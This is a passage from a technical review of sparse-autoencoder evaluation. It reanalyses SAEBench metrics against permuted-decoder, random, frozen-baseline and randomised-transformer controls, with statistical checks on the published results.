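The reconstruction cancels out, so a bad reconstruction alone cannot lower the score. Zeroing latents changes the probe's output by −Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · p), which again depends on the decoder directions dᵢ. On a text where the "she" latent fires at strength 4, zeroing it lowers the gender probe's output by 6 with the trained decoder and by 0.4 after the swap.

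The evaluator computes the attributions with the autoencoder's own decoder, so when that decoder is permuted, the evaluator still picks the best accidental pairings from 16,384 latents. Even so, the permuted decoder's average SCR score is −0.002. The spread of 0.039 shows that its edits affect the classifier, making it better in some runs and worse in others. Edits with random weights have almost no effect, with a spread of only 0.001.

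Chanin instead says that SCR ranks latents only by the difference in their activations, and that the TPP probes take latents as input. If the probes did take latents as input, zeroing a latent would change that input directly, and TPP would be an encoder-only benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues state in both papers that the probes work on the model's activations, and TPP can fall after a shuffle only if their description is correct.

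RAVEL depends on the decoder even more heavily. The evaluator does not add the reconstruction error back, so the decoder has to supply the whole vector, including everything about Paris that the edit should leave alone. Omitting the error matters a great deal for a damaged autoencoder, but Karvonen and colleagues found that for trained ones it often changed the disentanglement score by only about 0.02.

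An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on RAVEL, but the permuted decoder scores only 0.290. This is the mean of the cause and isolation scores, so they add up to 0.58 and the isolation score can be no higher than that. Attributes that should have stayed the same therefore changed in at least 42 percent of tests. The permuted decoder misdirects the edits and also replaces the representation of Paris with a wrong vector. If the evaluator added the reconstruction error back, a permuted decoder would probably score closer to 0.5. Bad reconstruction therefore explains part of the fall from 0.697, though it cannot explain the fall in SCR.

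These results show that Chanin mislabels RAVEL disentanglement as an encoder-only metric elsewhere in the same paper. The trained and permuted autoencoders have identical encoders, but their RAVEL scores differ by 0.407. He uses the label when he discusses how scores vary between training runs, and again in his plots of training, where he groups RAVEL with sae-probes and autointerp. He also writes that the benchmarks he studied use only the encoder's output.

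The same reasoning applies to SAEBench measures that his experiment left out. The absorption test, as Karvonen and colleagues define it, compares how much different latents contribute to a probe's direction. Each contribution is the latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe. The test of deleting dangerous knowledge sets latents to negative values, which can affect the language model only through the decoder. Permuting the decoder should therefore change both scores, though nobody has reported the result.

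### Which falls are larger than the noise

In Chanin's summary, a benchmark passes if the control scores well below the trained autoencoder. By his count, TPP, SCR and RAVEL pass with the permuted decoder, and all six pass with random weights. Whether a fall is real depends on its size relative to the reseed noise. If s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads in the table, the standard error of the difference between two three-run means is

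√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)

Permuting the decoder lowers the RAVEL score by 0.407, about 160 standard errors, and the SCR score by 0.210, nearly 8 standard errors. An SCR drop that large would happen less than 1 percent of the time if the permutation made no difference.

The TPP result is much weaker. The standard error is √((0.029² + 0.008²) / 3) ≈ 0.017, so the fall of 0.042 is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be convincing with many runs, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Welch's t-test allows for this and for unequal spreads. With about 2.3 degrees of freedom here, it requires a difference of about 3.8 standard errors at the 5 percent level, and the p-value is about 0.12. The fall with random weights is 2.6 standard errors, which also misses the threshold. The three runs therefore do not support the claim that TPP falls well outside its reseed noise.

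The claim is probably still true. The formula for the edit gives a good reason to expect a fall. Chanin also ran TPP five times on the same trained autoencoder at the default settings, and the mean score was 0.037, with a spread of 0.015. The permuted decoder's score is about 4 standard errors below that mean, on 6 degrees of freedom, which is significant at the 1 percent level. The two sets of runs may have used slightly different settings, so this comparison supports the claim but doesn't replace more runs of the experiment.

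TPP at N = 10 is a poor setting for such a test because the trained autoencoder's score is so close to zero. Chanin's rule for comparing two single runs requires their scores to differ by 3.93 times the spread. The spread here is 0.015, so the required difference is 0.059, which is more than the trained autoencoder's whole score. With 500 latents zeroed, the score is 0.400 and the spread is only 0.006, so a control would make the test much clearer, although TPP has other faults at that setting. Chanin reports the controls only for N = 10.

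The spreads also measure only the variation between repeated evaluations. Chanin appears to have built each control once, so the spreads do not show how much the score varies between random shuffles. This could matter for SCR and TPP, where ten accidental pairings determine the result, but it is unlikely to matter for RAVEL because the fall is so large.

### Why random weights score so well

The L0-matched random autoencoder scores 0.744 on sparse probing and 0.745 on sae-probes. Chanin calls these scores a "no-information floor" and warns that a reader could mistake a random projection for a weak but meaningful autoencoder. The warning is right, but the name is misleading because even random latents carry information about the text.

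Guessing would score lower, at most about 0.65 on average. Karvonen and colleagues report that a probe on a few raw entries of the activation vector scores 0.65 on SAEBench's default tasks, and a fitted probe should do at least as well as always giving the more common answer.

Part of the explanation is that multiplying a set of vectors by a large enough random matrix keeps the distances between them roughly the same, with high probability (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). If the activations for French texts lie far from those for other texts, their random projections do too. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, use this property to justify an untrained baseline for sparse codes. They multiply the input by a fixed random matrix, divide the outputs into groups, and keep only the largest in each group. They treat this baseline as a lower bound because it learns nothing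 from the data.

This explains why the whole code is informative, but not why five latents are enough. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short argument that separates the two. Suppose that a rotation Q turns the latents z into z′ = Qᵀz, and that a probe on the original latents has weights a. A probe on the rotated latents with weights a′ = Qᵀa then gives exactly the same output:

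a′ᵀz′ = aᵀQQᵀz = aᵀz

Rotating the latents therefore loses no information for a probe that uses all of them, but it can lose a lot for a probe that uses only a few, because the rotation may spread the information over all the latents. Sparse probing is meant to measure how much of the information is concentrated in a few latents, and random weights do nothing to concentrate it.

The rest of the explanation is selection. The probe uses the best five of 16,384 latents, and with so many to choose from, some will line up with the concept by chance. A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that two equally common classes have average activations 8 units apart, where a unit is the standard deviation within each class along any direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.021, with the line between the two averages.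 Ignoring firing thresholds, the accuracies are:

- A typical random latent separates the classes by 8 × 0.021 ≈ 0.17 units and classifies 53 percent of texts correctly.
- The best of 16,384 random latents has a cosine similarity of about 0.086, separates them by 0.69 units, and classifies 63 percent correctly.
- The best five together classify about 76 percent correctly.
- A learned latent with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would classify 88 percent correctly by itself.

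The distance of 8 is arbitrary, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so it means little that 76 percent is close to the measured score. But the example shows that selecting from thousands of nearly useless latents can produce a fairly good classifier. The evaluator measures accuracy on new texts, so this is not overfitting. The selected latents do differ between the classes, although training did not create that difference.

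Korznikov and colleagues found an even higher floor with frozen baselines, which scored only 3 to 8 percent below trained autoencoders on five-latent probing. However, those baselines are partly trained.

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that a randomly initialised autoencoder did relatively well on TPP. They attributed this to its L0 of about 9,000, nearly four times the number of dimensions in the activation vector. Chanin's random autoencoder, with its L0 matched, scored 0.002. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the layer, but the contrast suggests that TPP could have appeared unable to distinguish trained weights from random ones if L0 had not been matched.

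The mix of test passages is a simpler explanation for the autointerp floor. Ten of the 14 passages for each latent are random. If none of those ten makes the latent fire, answering "no" every time gives an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.714. The random autoencoder's 0.694 is slightly below this, so its latents need not be interpretable at all to get that score. The trained autoencoder's 0.790 is only 0.076 above the 0.714 baseline.

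### Reading a score from its floor

One way to take the floor into account is to ask how far the trained autoencoder has moved from the random score towards a perfect one:

adjusted score = (trained − random) / (1 − random)

For sparse probing, this is (0.858 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.45. The probe misclassifies 25.6 percent of texts with random latents and 14.2 percent with trained latents, so training removes about 45 percent of the errors.

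| Benchmark | Raw score | Random floor | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.45 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.53 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.31 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.21 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.57 |

The table omits TPP because it cannot reach a perfect score of 1. Even after an edit destroys all information about a class, the probe for that class can still be correct some of the time by chance. Among the other five benchmarks, RAVEL moves from fourth place to first, and autointerp drops from 0.790 to less than a third of the available range.

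The random autoencoder's score is not always the right zero point. On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, well above the random autoencoder's 0.291. A score of 1 may also be unrealistic, since Karvonen and colleagues reached only 0.87 with a supervised method trained for the task. If RAVEL scores are rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.87 becomes 1, the trained autoencoder scores 0.53. On autointerp, always answering "no" scores 0.714, and using that as the zero point gives the trained autoencoder a rescaled score of 0.27.

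Because raw scores include the floor, they make trained autoencoders look better than they are and make the differences between them look smaller. At the default settings, the Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,384 and about 65,000 latents score 0.871 and 0.852 on sparse probing. The difference of 0.019 is about 2 percent of either score, but a sixth of the 0.114 gap between trained and random weights in Chanin's experiment.

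A floor applies only to the language model, layer and settings it was measured on. Chanin reports a sae-probes score of 0.724 for a trained autoencoder on GPT-2 small, at the default settings with k = 5. This does not show that the autoencoder is worse than random, because the higher score of 0.745 for random weights was measured on a different model, Gemma-2-2B, and probably at different settings. Determining how much of the 0.724 came from training would require an L0-matched random autoencoder for GPT-2 small.

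## Do trained sparse autoencoders beat ones with frozen random parts?

An L0-matched random autoencoder has no trained parts, so beating it is easy. A frozen baseline is harder to beat because training adjusts everything except the frozen part. Korznikov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their frozen baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In their detailed results, however, which they extended in a November 2026 revision, fully trained autoencoders beat every baseline on reconstruction and most baselines on the other tests, and no single baseline produced all three headline scores.

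### The training runs

The main experiments use the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers repeated them at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The Llama autoencoders have 131,072 latents, which is 32 per dimension, as in the Gemma autoencoders. Each autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers tried L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. They gave the trained autoencoders and the baselines the same data, in the same order, with the same hyperparameters.

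They tested reconstruction, sparse probing, RAVEL (their measure of causal editing) and automated interpretation. In their version of automated interpretation, a language model judges 100 passages for each of 200 latents. Half of the passages make the latent fire, so always answering "no" scores 0.5. The same strategy scores 0.714 in SAEBench's version, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

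The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. "Uniform" and "covariance" are the two ways of drawing the random vectors.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 ± 0.000 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
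| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.112 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

The frozen decoder with covariance-matched directions achieves the headline probing score of 0.69 but scores only 0.554 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder achieves the headline editing score of 0.73 but scores 0.659 on single-latent probing. The fully trained autoencoder scores 0.72 on both probing and editing.

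On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, so the raw scores make the gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder look smaller than it is. The trained autoencoder scores 0.220 above 0.5, while the frozen decoder scores 0.054 above it, about a quarter as much. The frozen encoder with uniform vectors scores 0.141 above it, nearly two thirds as much as the trained autoencoder.

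The headline figures also use the easier probing test. With five latents, the soft-frozen decoder misclassifies 27.7 percent of texts, against 15.1 percent for the trained autoencoder, so its accuracy is 15 percent lower. The shortfall of 3 to 8 percent mentioned earlier is smaller because it uses whichever baseline did best at each layer. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gaps widen with five latents, and suggest that frozen baselines are worse at dividing a concept among complementary latents.

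The JumpReLU results are similar, except for a closer match on single-latent probing, where the frozen decoder with uniform directions scores 0.702 and the trained autoencoder scores 0.704. On five-latent probing, the scores are 0.771 and 0.843, and on RAVEL they are 0.591 and 0.722.

### How many of the gaps are significant?

The revision tests each gap with Welch's t-test. Two architectures, three combinations of model and layer, and five baselines make 30 comparisons for each metric. The trained autoencoder is significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. The other 19 of the 60 probing and RAVEL comparisons, nearly a third, show no significant difference, although the paper's text gives the figure as roughly a quarter.

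A non-significant gap does not show that two autoencoders are equally good. The trained autoencoder has the higher average in all 30 probing comparisons and in 28 of the 30 RAVEL comparisons. The two exceptions are the soft-frozen decoders at layer 12. The comparisons are not independent, because each trained autoencoder is compared with five baselines, but a tie would probably have produced a more even split.

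The tests are also weak. The counts of 21 and 20 follow exactly from the published averages and spreads if each variant had three runs and the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an advantage for the trained autoencoder. Two-sided tests, like those used for TPP in the previous section, would give about 14 significant gaps for each metric. The headline probing gap is 0.029, but with three runs and the spreads in the table, it would have to be about 0.04 to be significant even in a one-sided test. Chanin found that reseed noise alone can make two single runs of this benchmark differ by up to 0.035. The data therefore cannot show whether 0.69 and 0.72 differ.

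The five-latent scores are more informative, but the revision does not test them for significance. When the same one-sided test is applied to the published numbers, the trained autoencoder scores significantly higher in 28 of 30 comparisons. The exceptions are the two soft-frozen decoders for Llama-3-8B. The claim that baselines match trained autoencoders on sparse probing therefore depends heavily on using a single latent.

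However, some of the trained autoencoder's wins mean little. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B has an explained variance of exactly 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, so its training evidently collapsed. The shared hyperparameters may have been unsuitable for it. A frozen JumpReLU encoder at layer 12 also reconstructs its input no better than the mean activation.

RAVEL has a further problem outside layer 12, where the trained autoencoders score barely above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. They score 0.511 and 0.512 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.527 and 0.533 on Llama-3-8B. One likely reason is that by these layers the model has already copied most of what it needs about Paris to later tokens, so an edit to "Paris" comes too late. All the scores at these layers are close because hardly any editing takes place, but Korznikov and colleagues take the similarity as confirmation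 that their result holds across layers and models. These settings also account for 12 of the 20 significant RAVEL gaps. Layer 12 is the only setting where RAVEL gives the trained autoencoder much room to win, and there it wins significantly against every baseline except the soft-frozen decoder.

### What a frozen decoder leaves trained

Sparse probing and automated interpretation are encoder-only benchmarks, and the autoencoders with frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have fully trained encoders. Their high scores on these benchmarks therefore do not show that random latents are interpretable. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder averages 0.88 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the trained one. An encoder can evidently learn to fire on recognisable concepts even if the decoder directions must stay within 37 degrees of random ones.

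The frozen encoder is a better test of these benchmarks because it fixes the weights they depend on and trains only the firing thresholds and the decoder. Its scores are clearly lower. Only about 30 percent of its latents score above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Its best five-latent probing score in the table is 0.731, close to the 0.744 that Chanin measured for an L0-matched random autoencoder at different settings.

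Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probing scores to chance correlations in a very large dictionary. This explanation fits the frozen encoder, but the frozen decoder is the best baseline on probing, and its encoder can learn to detect the concept. The researchers also examined the texts that activate the highest-scoring latents of the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, and found latents for words expressing kindness, expressions about future events and names of sports teams. These examples show that the baselines contain such latents, but not how common they are.

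*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) improves single-latent probing accuracy by changing the encoder. An ordinary encoder's dot products grow with the length of the activation vector. The paper replaces them with a score based on cosine similarity, then trains the whole autoencoder. Averaged over three training seeds, single-latent accuracy rises from 0.667 to about 0.81, while reconstruction stays the same. Two autoencoders that reconstruct equally well can therefore differ on this benchmark by nearly five times the gap between a trained autoencoder and one with a frozen decoder (between 0.69 and 0.72). The decoder trains along with the new encoder, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the encoder's effect.

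### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that equals the trained autoencoder on causal editing, so the headline claim about editing depends on it. Korznikov and colleagues' argument that it can align with features only by luck rests on a bound on the chance that a random starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least τ with a given feature direction in n dimensions:

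P ≤ exp(−nτ²/2)

With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, the exponent is about −737. Multiplying the exponential by the number of latents, 73,728, gives the earlier figure of less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

The bound applies only to exact alignment. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. About half of all latents start slightly closer than perpendicular, so roughly 37,000 latents can reach at least 0.6 for any given feature direction. In a fully frozen decoder, the best of the 73,728 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.09.

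The revision adds stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95. The similarity a latent can reach with a feature follows from the limit τ and its starting similarity c:

reach = τc + √(1 − τ²) √(1 − c²)

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest angle | Reach from a perpendicular start | Reach from the best start (c = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.40 |
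| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Even a limit of 0.95 allows more than four times the similarity that the best frozen direction has. The stricter limits reduce what the decoder can learn, but they do not make it close to random in practice.

The limit does rule out close alignment. To reach a similarity of 0.8 under the main setting, a latent would have to start at 0.28 or more. By the same bound, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents starts that high is about 10⁻³⁴. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore find practically no features if a feature counts as found only at a similarity of at least 0.8, the threshold in the same paper's synthetic experiment.

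Latents can also make up for each other's random parts. Suppose that g latents fire together at equal strength and that each has moved as far as it can towards the same feature direction v. Latent i then has the direction 0.8uᵢ + 0.6v, where uᵢ is its random start. The learned parts add up to a length of 0.6g. The random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they add up to a length of only about 0.8√g. The cosine similarity between the combined direction and v is

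0.6g / √(0.36g² + 0.64g)

The cosine similarity between v and the sum of the soft-frozen latents is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten. The ten fully frozen directions most similar to v, out of 73,728, would together reach only about 0.25. A small group of soft-frozen latents can therefore represent a direction well even though no single latent in the group can.

This matters for RAVEL, which tests large groups of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ran RAVEL's city-country task at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. The mask selected 2,828 latents in a TopK autoencoder, 3,654 in a Matryoshka one and 12,900 in a ReLU one. Only the selected latents that are active on the two cities affect a given edit, but the benchmark does not require any individual latent to represent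 "country". A soft-frozen decoder could score well because its latents work in groups, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Two of the baselines give good evidence that even limited learning in the decoder matters. The uniform frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder start from the same kind of random directions, and both have trained encoders, but the soft-frozen decoder's directions can move by up to 37 degrees. This movement raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, which closes 84 percent of the gap to the fully trained autoencoder, and raises the RAVEL score from 0.562 to 0.728.

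### Is sparse autoencoder training lazy?

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen limit to test whether training is lazy, meaning that it makes only very small adjustments to the random starting weights. Their evidence for lazy training is the early plateau described above, which they saw in a JumpReLU run. After 10 percent of that run, explained variance was 0.82, and they report that the similarities between decoder directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

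A similarity of 0.8 allows more than a very small adjustment, since a direction that has turned by 37 degrees gets 36 percent of its squared length from its learned part. The soft-frozen JumpReLU decoder ended training with an explained variance of 0.789, slightly below the 0.80 that the unrestricted run had reached after 5 percent of its training. Some of the unrestricted decoder's directions had probably moved past the limit by then and were already useful. The histograms in the paper cover only the first tenth of training, so they don't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

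Another test is to compare autoencoders trained from different random seeds. If training is lazy, their decoder directions should not match closely. If two latents start in unrelated directions and both move as far towards the same feature as the soft-frozen limit allows, they share only the learned part, so their similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Even two latents with the best starts would reach only about 0.45. A match well above that would mean at least one of the latents had moved further than the limit.

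The published match rates vary widely:

- In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 percent of latents have a match in a second autoencoder when each has 512 latents. The share is 87.0 percent with 4,096 latents and 54.5 percent with 32,768.
- In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1 to 3.9 percent match across seeds. A match there requires that two latents be each other's nearest neighbours, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

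The papers use different models and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The first result is hard to reconcile with lazy training as a general rule, at least for small autoencoders. The second result fits lazy training better, but *How Pruning Reshapes Features* offers another explanation. It proposes that a large dictionary allows many equally good sparse decompositions of the same activations, in which case two autoencoders trained from different seeds could both learn a great deal and still end up with different directions.

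The amount of training also matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained groups of autoencoders on increasing numbers of tokens and estimated how often each latent reappears across seeds. With more training, the share of latents that almost always reappear kept growing, but at a slowing rate. The share that almost never reappear fell early, then levelled off above zero. Some latents thus converge on directions that the data determine, while others still depend on the random start. Lazy training may describe the second group, and it is more plausible for very wide autoencoders such as those of Korznikov and colleagues, but it does not seem to describe sparse autoencoders in general.

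### A random encoder in symbolic matching

A study from October 2026 compared trained and random latents on a practical task outside the usual benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* looks for the counterpart of a symbol in a different formal system. One task takes a mathematical problem written for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, and finds the same problem among statements written for HOL Light, another such program. The method has four steps:

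1. A language model, Gemma-2-9B in the main experiments, reads the symbol in its usual context.
2. The encoder turns the activations at layer 20 into 131,072 latents, and the method averages these over the symbol's tokens.
3. The method multiplies each latent by a rarity weight, log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of symbols and n is the number on which the latent fires. It sets negative weights to zero.
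4. It ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted latents with those of the query.

The method never uses the decoder. For the control, the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same width and nearly the same average L0, and left everything else unchanged. Before running it, they wrote down that they would attribute their results to rarity weighting of sparse codes in general if the random encoder came within noise of the trained one on at least 8 of 16 tasks.

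The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of the next 17 comparisons and tied in the other, which involved C# programs. It also won all three later comparisons on biomedical vocabularies. The random encoder with rarity weights did worse on every task than comparing the model's original activations directly.

The table gives four of the results. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right candidate comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. NELL and DBpedia are large databases of facts.

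| Task | Random, no weights | Trained, no weights | Random, rarity weights | Trained, rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.484 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.156 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.482 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.976 |

Without rarity weights, the trained encoder has little or no advantage, and on two of these tasks it does worse than the random one. This is because a few trained latents fire on nearly everything. One of them, automatically described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99 percent of tokens in a large text collection and makes unrelated symbols look alike. When the weights suppress such latents, the trained encoder does far better than the random one. The same weights lower the random encoder's score on HOL Light from 0.484 to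 0.349, so its rare latents are evidently not the informative ones.

The random encoder's uneven firing, described earlier, could explain part of the difference, especially since the rarity weights depend on how often each latent fires. But it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 0.549 on HOL Light.

These results don't contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues. The random encoder here has no learned weights, so it is closest to their frozen encoder, which also did clearly worse than a trained one. Their strongest baselines all have trained encoders, and a method that uses only the encoder might work well with those too. This study shows that learned encoder weights are useful for this task, but it provides no evidence about the decoder.

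### From a verdict on autoencoders to one on metrics

Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions. The first version's abstract ended by claiming that sparse autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted alongside it called the autoencoders "barely better than random baselines". In the abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they instead conclude that current evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. They also limit the synthetic result to three of the four architectures tested.

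The narrower conclusion is easier to defend. If a baseline scores as well as a trained autoencoder, the trained one may have learned little, the metric may be insensitive, or the baseline may have learned something meaningful with the parts that were free to change. The first version's conclusion requires that the trained autoencoder learned little. But RAVEL is insensitive at layer 19, and the baseline with the soft-frozen decoder may well have learned something meaningful.

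Even the narrower conclusion applies to some metrics more than others. The trained autoencoder clearly beats every baseline on explained variance and nearly all of them on five-latent probing. These gaps show that full training improves the scores, but they cannot show that the latents match the model's features. Single-latent probing and RAVEL are more concerning, because an autoencoder with a fully random decoder can score about 0.70 on single-latent probing, and one whose directions stay within 37 degrees of random ones can score about 0.73 on RAVEL.

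No rebuttal or independent replication seems to have been published yet. Hoang and colleagues cite the frozen baselines as performing comparably to fully trained autoencoders but do not retest them. A replication at layer 12 with more runs and the sae-probes benchmark would be useful. Chanin found that reseed noise on the benchmark's single-latent score is small enough to detect a difference of 0.004 between two runs, though variation between training runs would add to the noise.

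## What happens when the language model itself is randomised?

The permuted decoder, the random autoencoder and the frozen baselines all change the autoencoder and leave the language model alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) randomised the language model instead. They replaced the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with random numbers, then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the randomised transformers. In many settings, the automated interpretation and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

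### Five variants of each model

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers compared five variants:

| Variant | What is random | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Random layers | All weights except the token embeddings | The learned vector for each token |
| Fully random | All weights, including the embeddings | An arbitrary but fixed vector for each token |
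| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before Pythia's first training step | An arbitrary but fixed vector for each token |
| Noise control | The vector for a token, drawn afresh each time the token occurs | No consistent trace of the token |

They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each variant, by default with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active latents per token. A language model then described a sample of 100 latents, and a judge tested the descriptions by detection and fuzzing. In detection, the judge predicts whether a latent fires anywhere in an unmarked passage, much as in SAEBench. In fuzzing, some tokens are highlighted, and the judge decides whether these are the ones that activate the latent.

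The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing and always answering "no" both score 0.5, regardless of how many examples are correct.

### How close are the scores?

On Pythia-410m, the automated interpretation scores do not distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. For Pythia-6.9b, the paper's appendix lists the fuzzing scores of individual latents, two randomly sampled from every fourth layer. The 16 latents from the trained model average 0.85, while those from the model with random layers and the fully random model both average 0.87. The noise control averages 0.49, so the judge does not give high scores to everything.

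The similarity does not seem to come from poor training. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with a billion tokens and with between 16 and 128 latents per dimension, and found the same pattern. They also trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1b, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the default one, but its interpretation scores were similar. This can happen because the score averages over the latents an autoencoder has, so missing concepts do not lower it. Severe undertraining does affect the score, which dropped sharply in the later layers with only a million training tokens.

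Explained variance was also similar for trained and random models in many settings. Loss recovered is harder to interpret here, because a random model has almost no ability to predict text that an autoencoder could preserve. Suppose that its prediction loss is 10.90 normally, 10.80 when zeros replace the activations, and 10.85 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Then

loss recovered = (10.85 − 10.80) / (10.90 − 10.80) = 0.5

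The model predicts text about as badly as guessing in all three cases, so this 0.5 means nothing.

### Why do random models produce interpretable latents?

A random transformer's activations still carry information about the current token. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to the stream, so the embedding remains part of the sum at every depth. Random layers add other vectors, but these also depend partly on the token. The activation vectors for one token therefore tend to resemble each other, and an autoencoder can assign a latent to them. With 64 latents per dimension, an autoencoder for Pythia-6.9b has about 262,000 latents, roughly five for each token in the model's vocabulary.

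The examples in the appendix fit this explanation. At layer 24 of the fully random model, one latent fires on the word "vegetables" and scores 0.960. At layer 28 of the model with random layers, another fires on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.000. Some latents reflect how the tokeniser splits words rather than any meaning. One at layer 12 of the fully random model fires on a fragment shared by "commuter" and the surname Duterte and scores 0.902.

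Heap and colleagues suggest, as a second reason, that random networks may preserve or even increase the sparse structure of their input. They tested this on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Autoencoders reconstructed the structured data with much sparser codes than the noise. They then passed both datasets through a random two-layer network and trained autoencoders on the outputs. The difference nearly disappeared, because both sets of outputs allowed fairly sparse codes. With GloVe word vectors, an older way of representing words as numbers, the random network improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for both the vectors and the matching noise.

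Gaussian noise contains no features to preserve, so the random network must create some of this sparsity itself. That could explain the good reconstruction scores on random models, but not why the latents are interpretable, because the noise control also passes through a network and its latents score no better than guessing. The consistent token vectors better explain the automated interpretation results.

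Learned embeddings are not necessary for a high interpretation score, since the fully random Pythia-6.9b, which has none, scores just as well as the variant with random layers. They could in principle help that variant, however. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) studies transformers in which only the embeddings are trained, to find out which functions the random layers already implement.

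### Measuring how abstract a latent is

A latent that detects one token is easy to describe, and it makes little difference to its score whether the language model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activations are spread over different tokens, using the entropy of the token distribution:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activations that fall on token t. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token, and it grows as the activations spread over more tokens. The published values seem to be normalised, since latents in the noise control average only 0.54 even though they fire on many different tokens.

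The table averages the published values for the Pythia-6.9b latents, with eight latents in each group:

| Variant | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random layers | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

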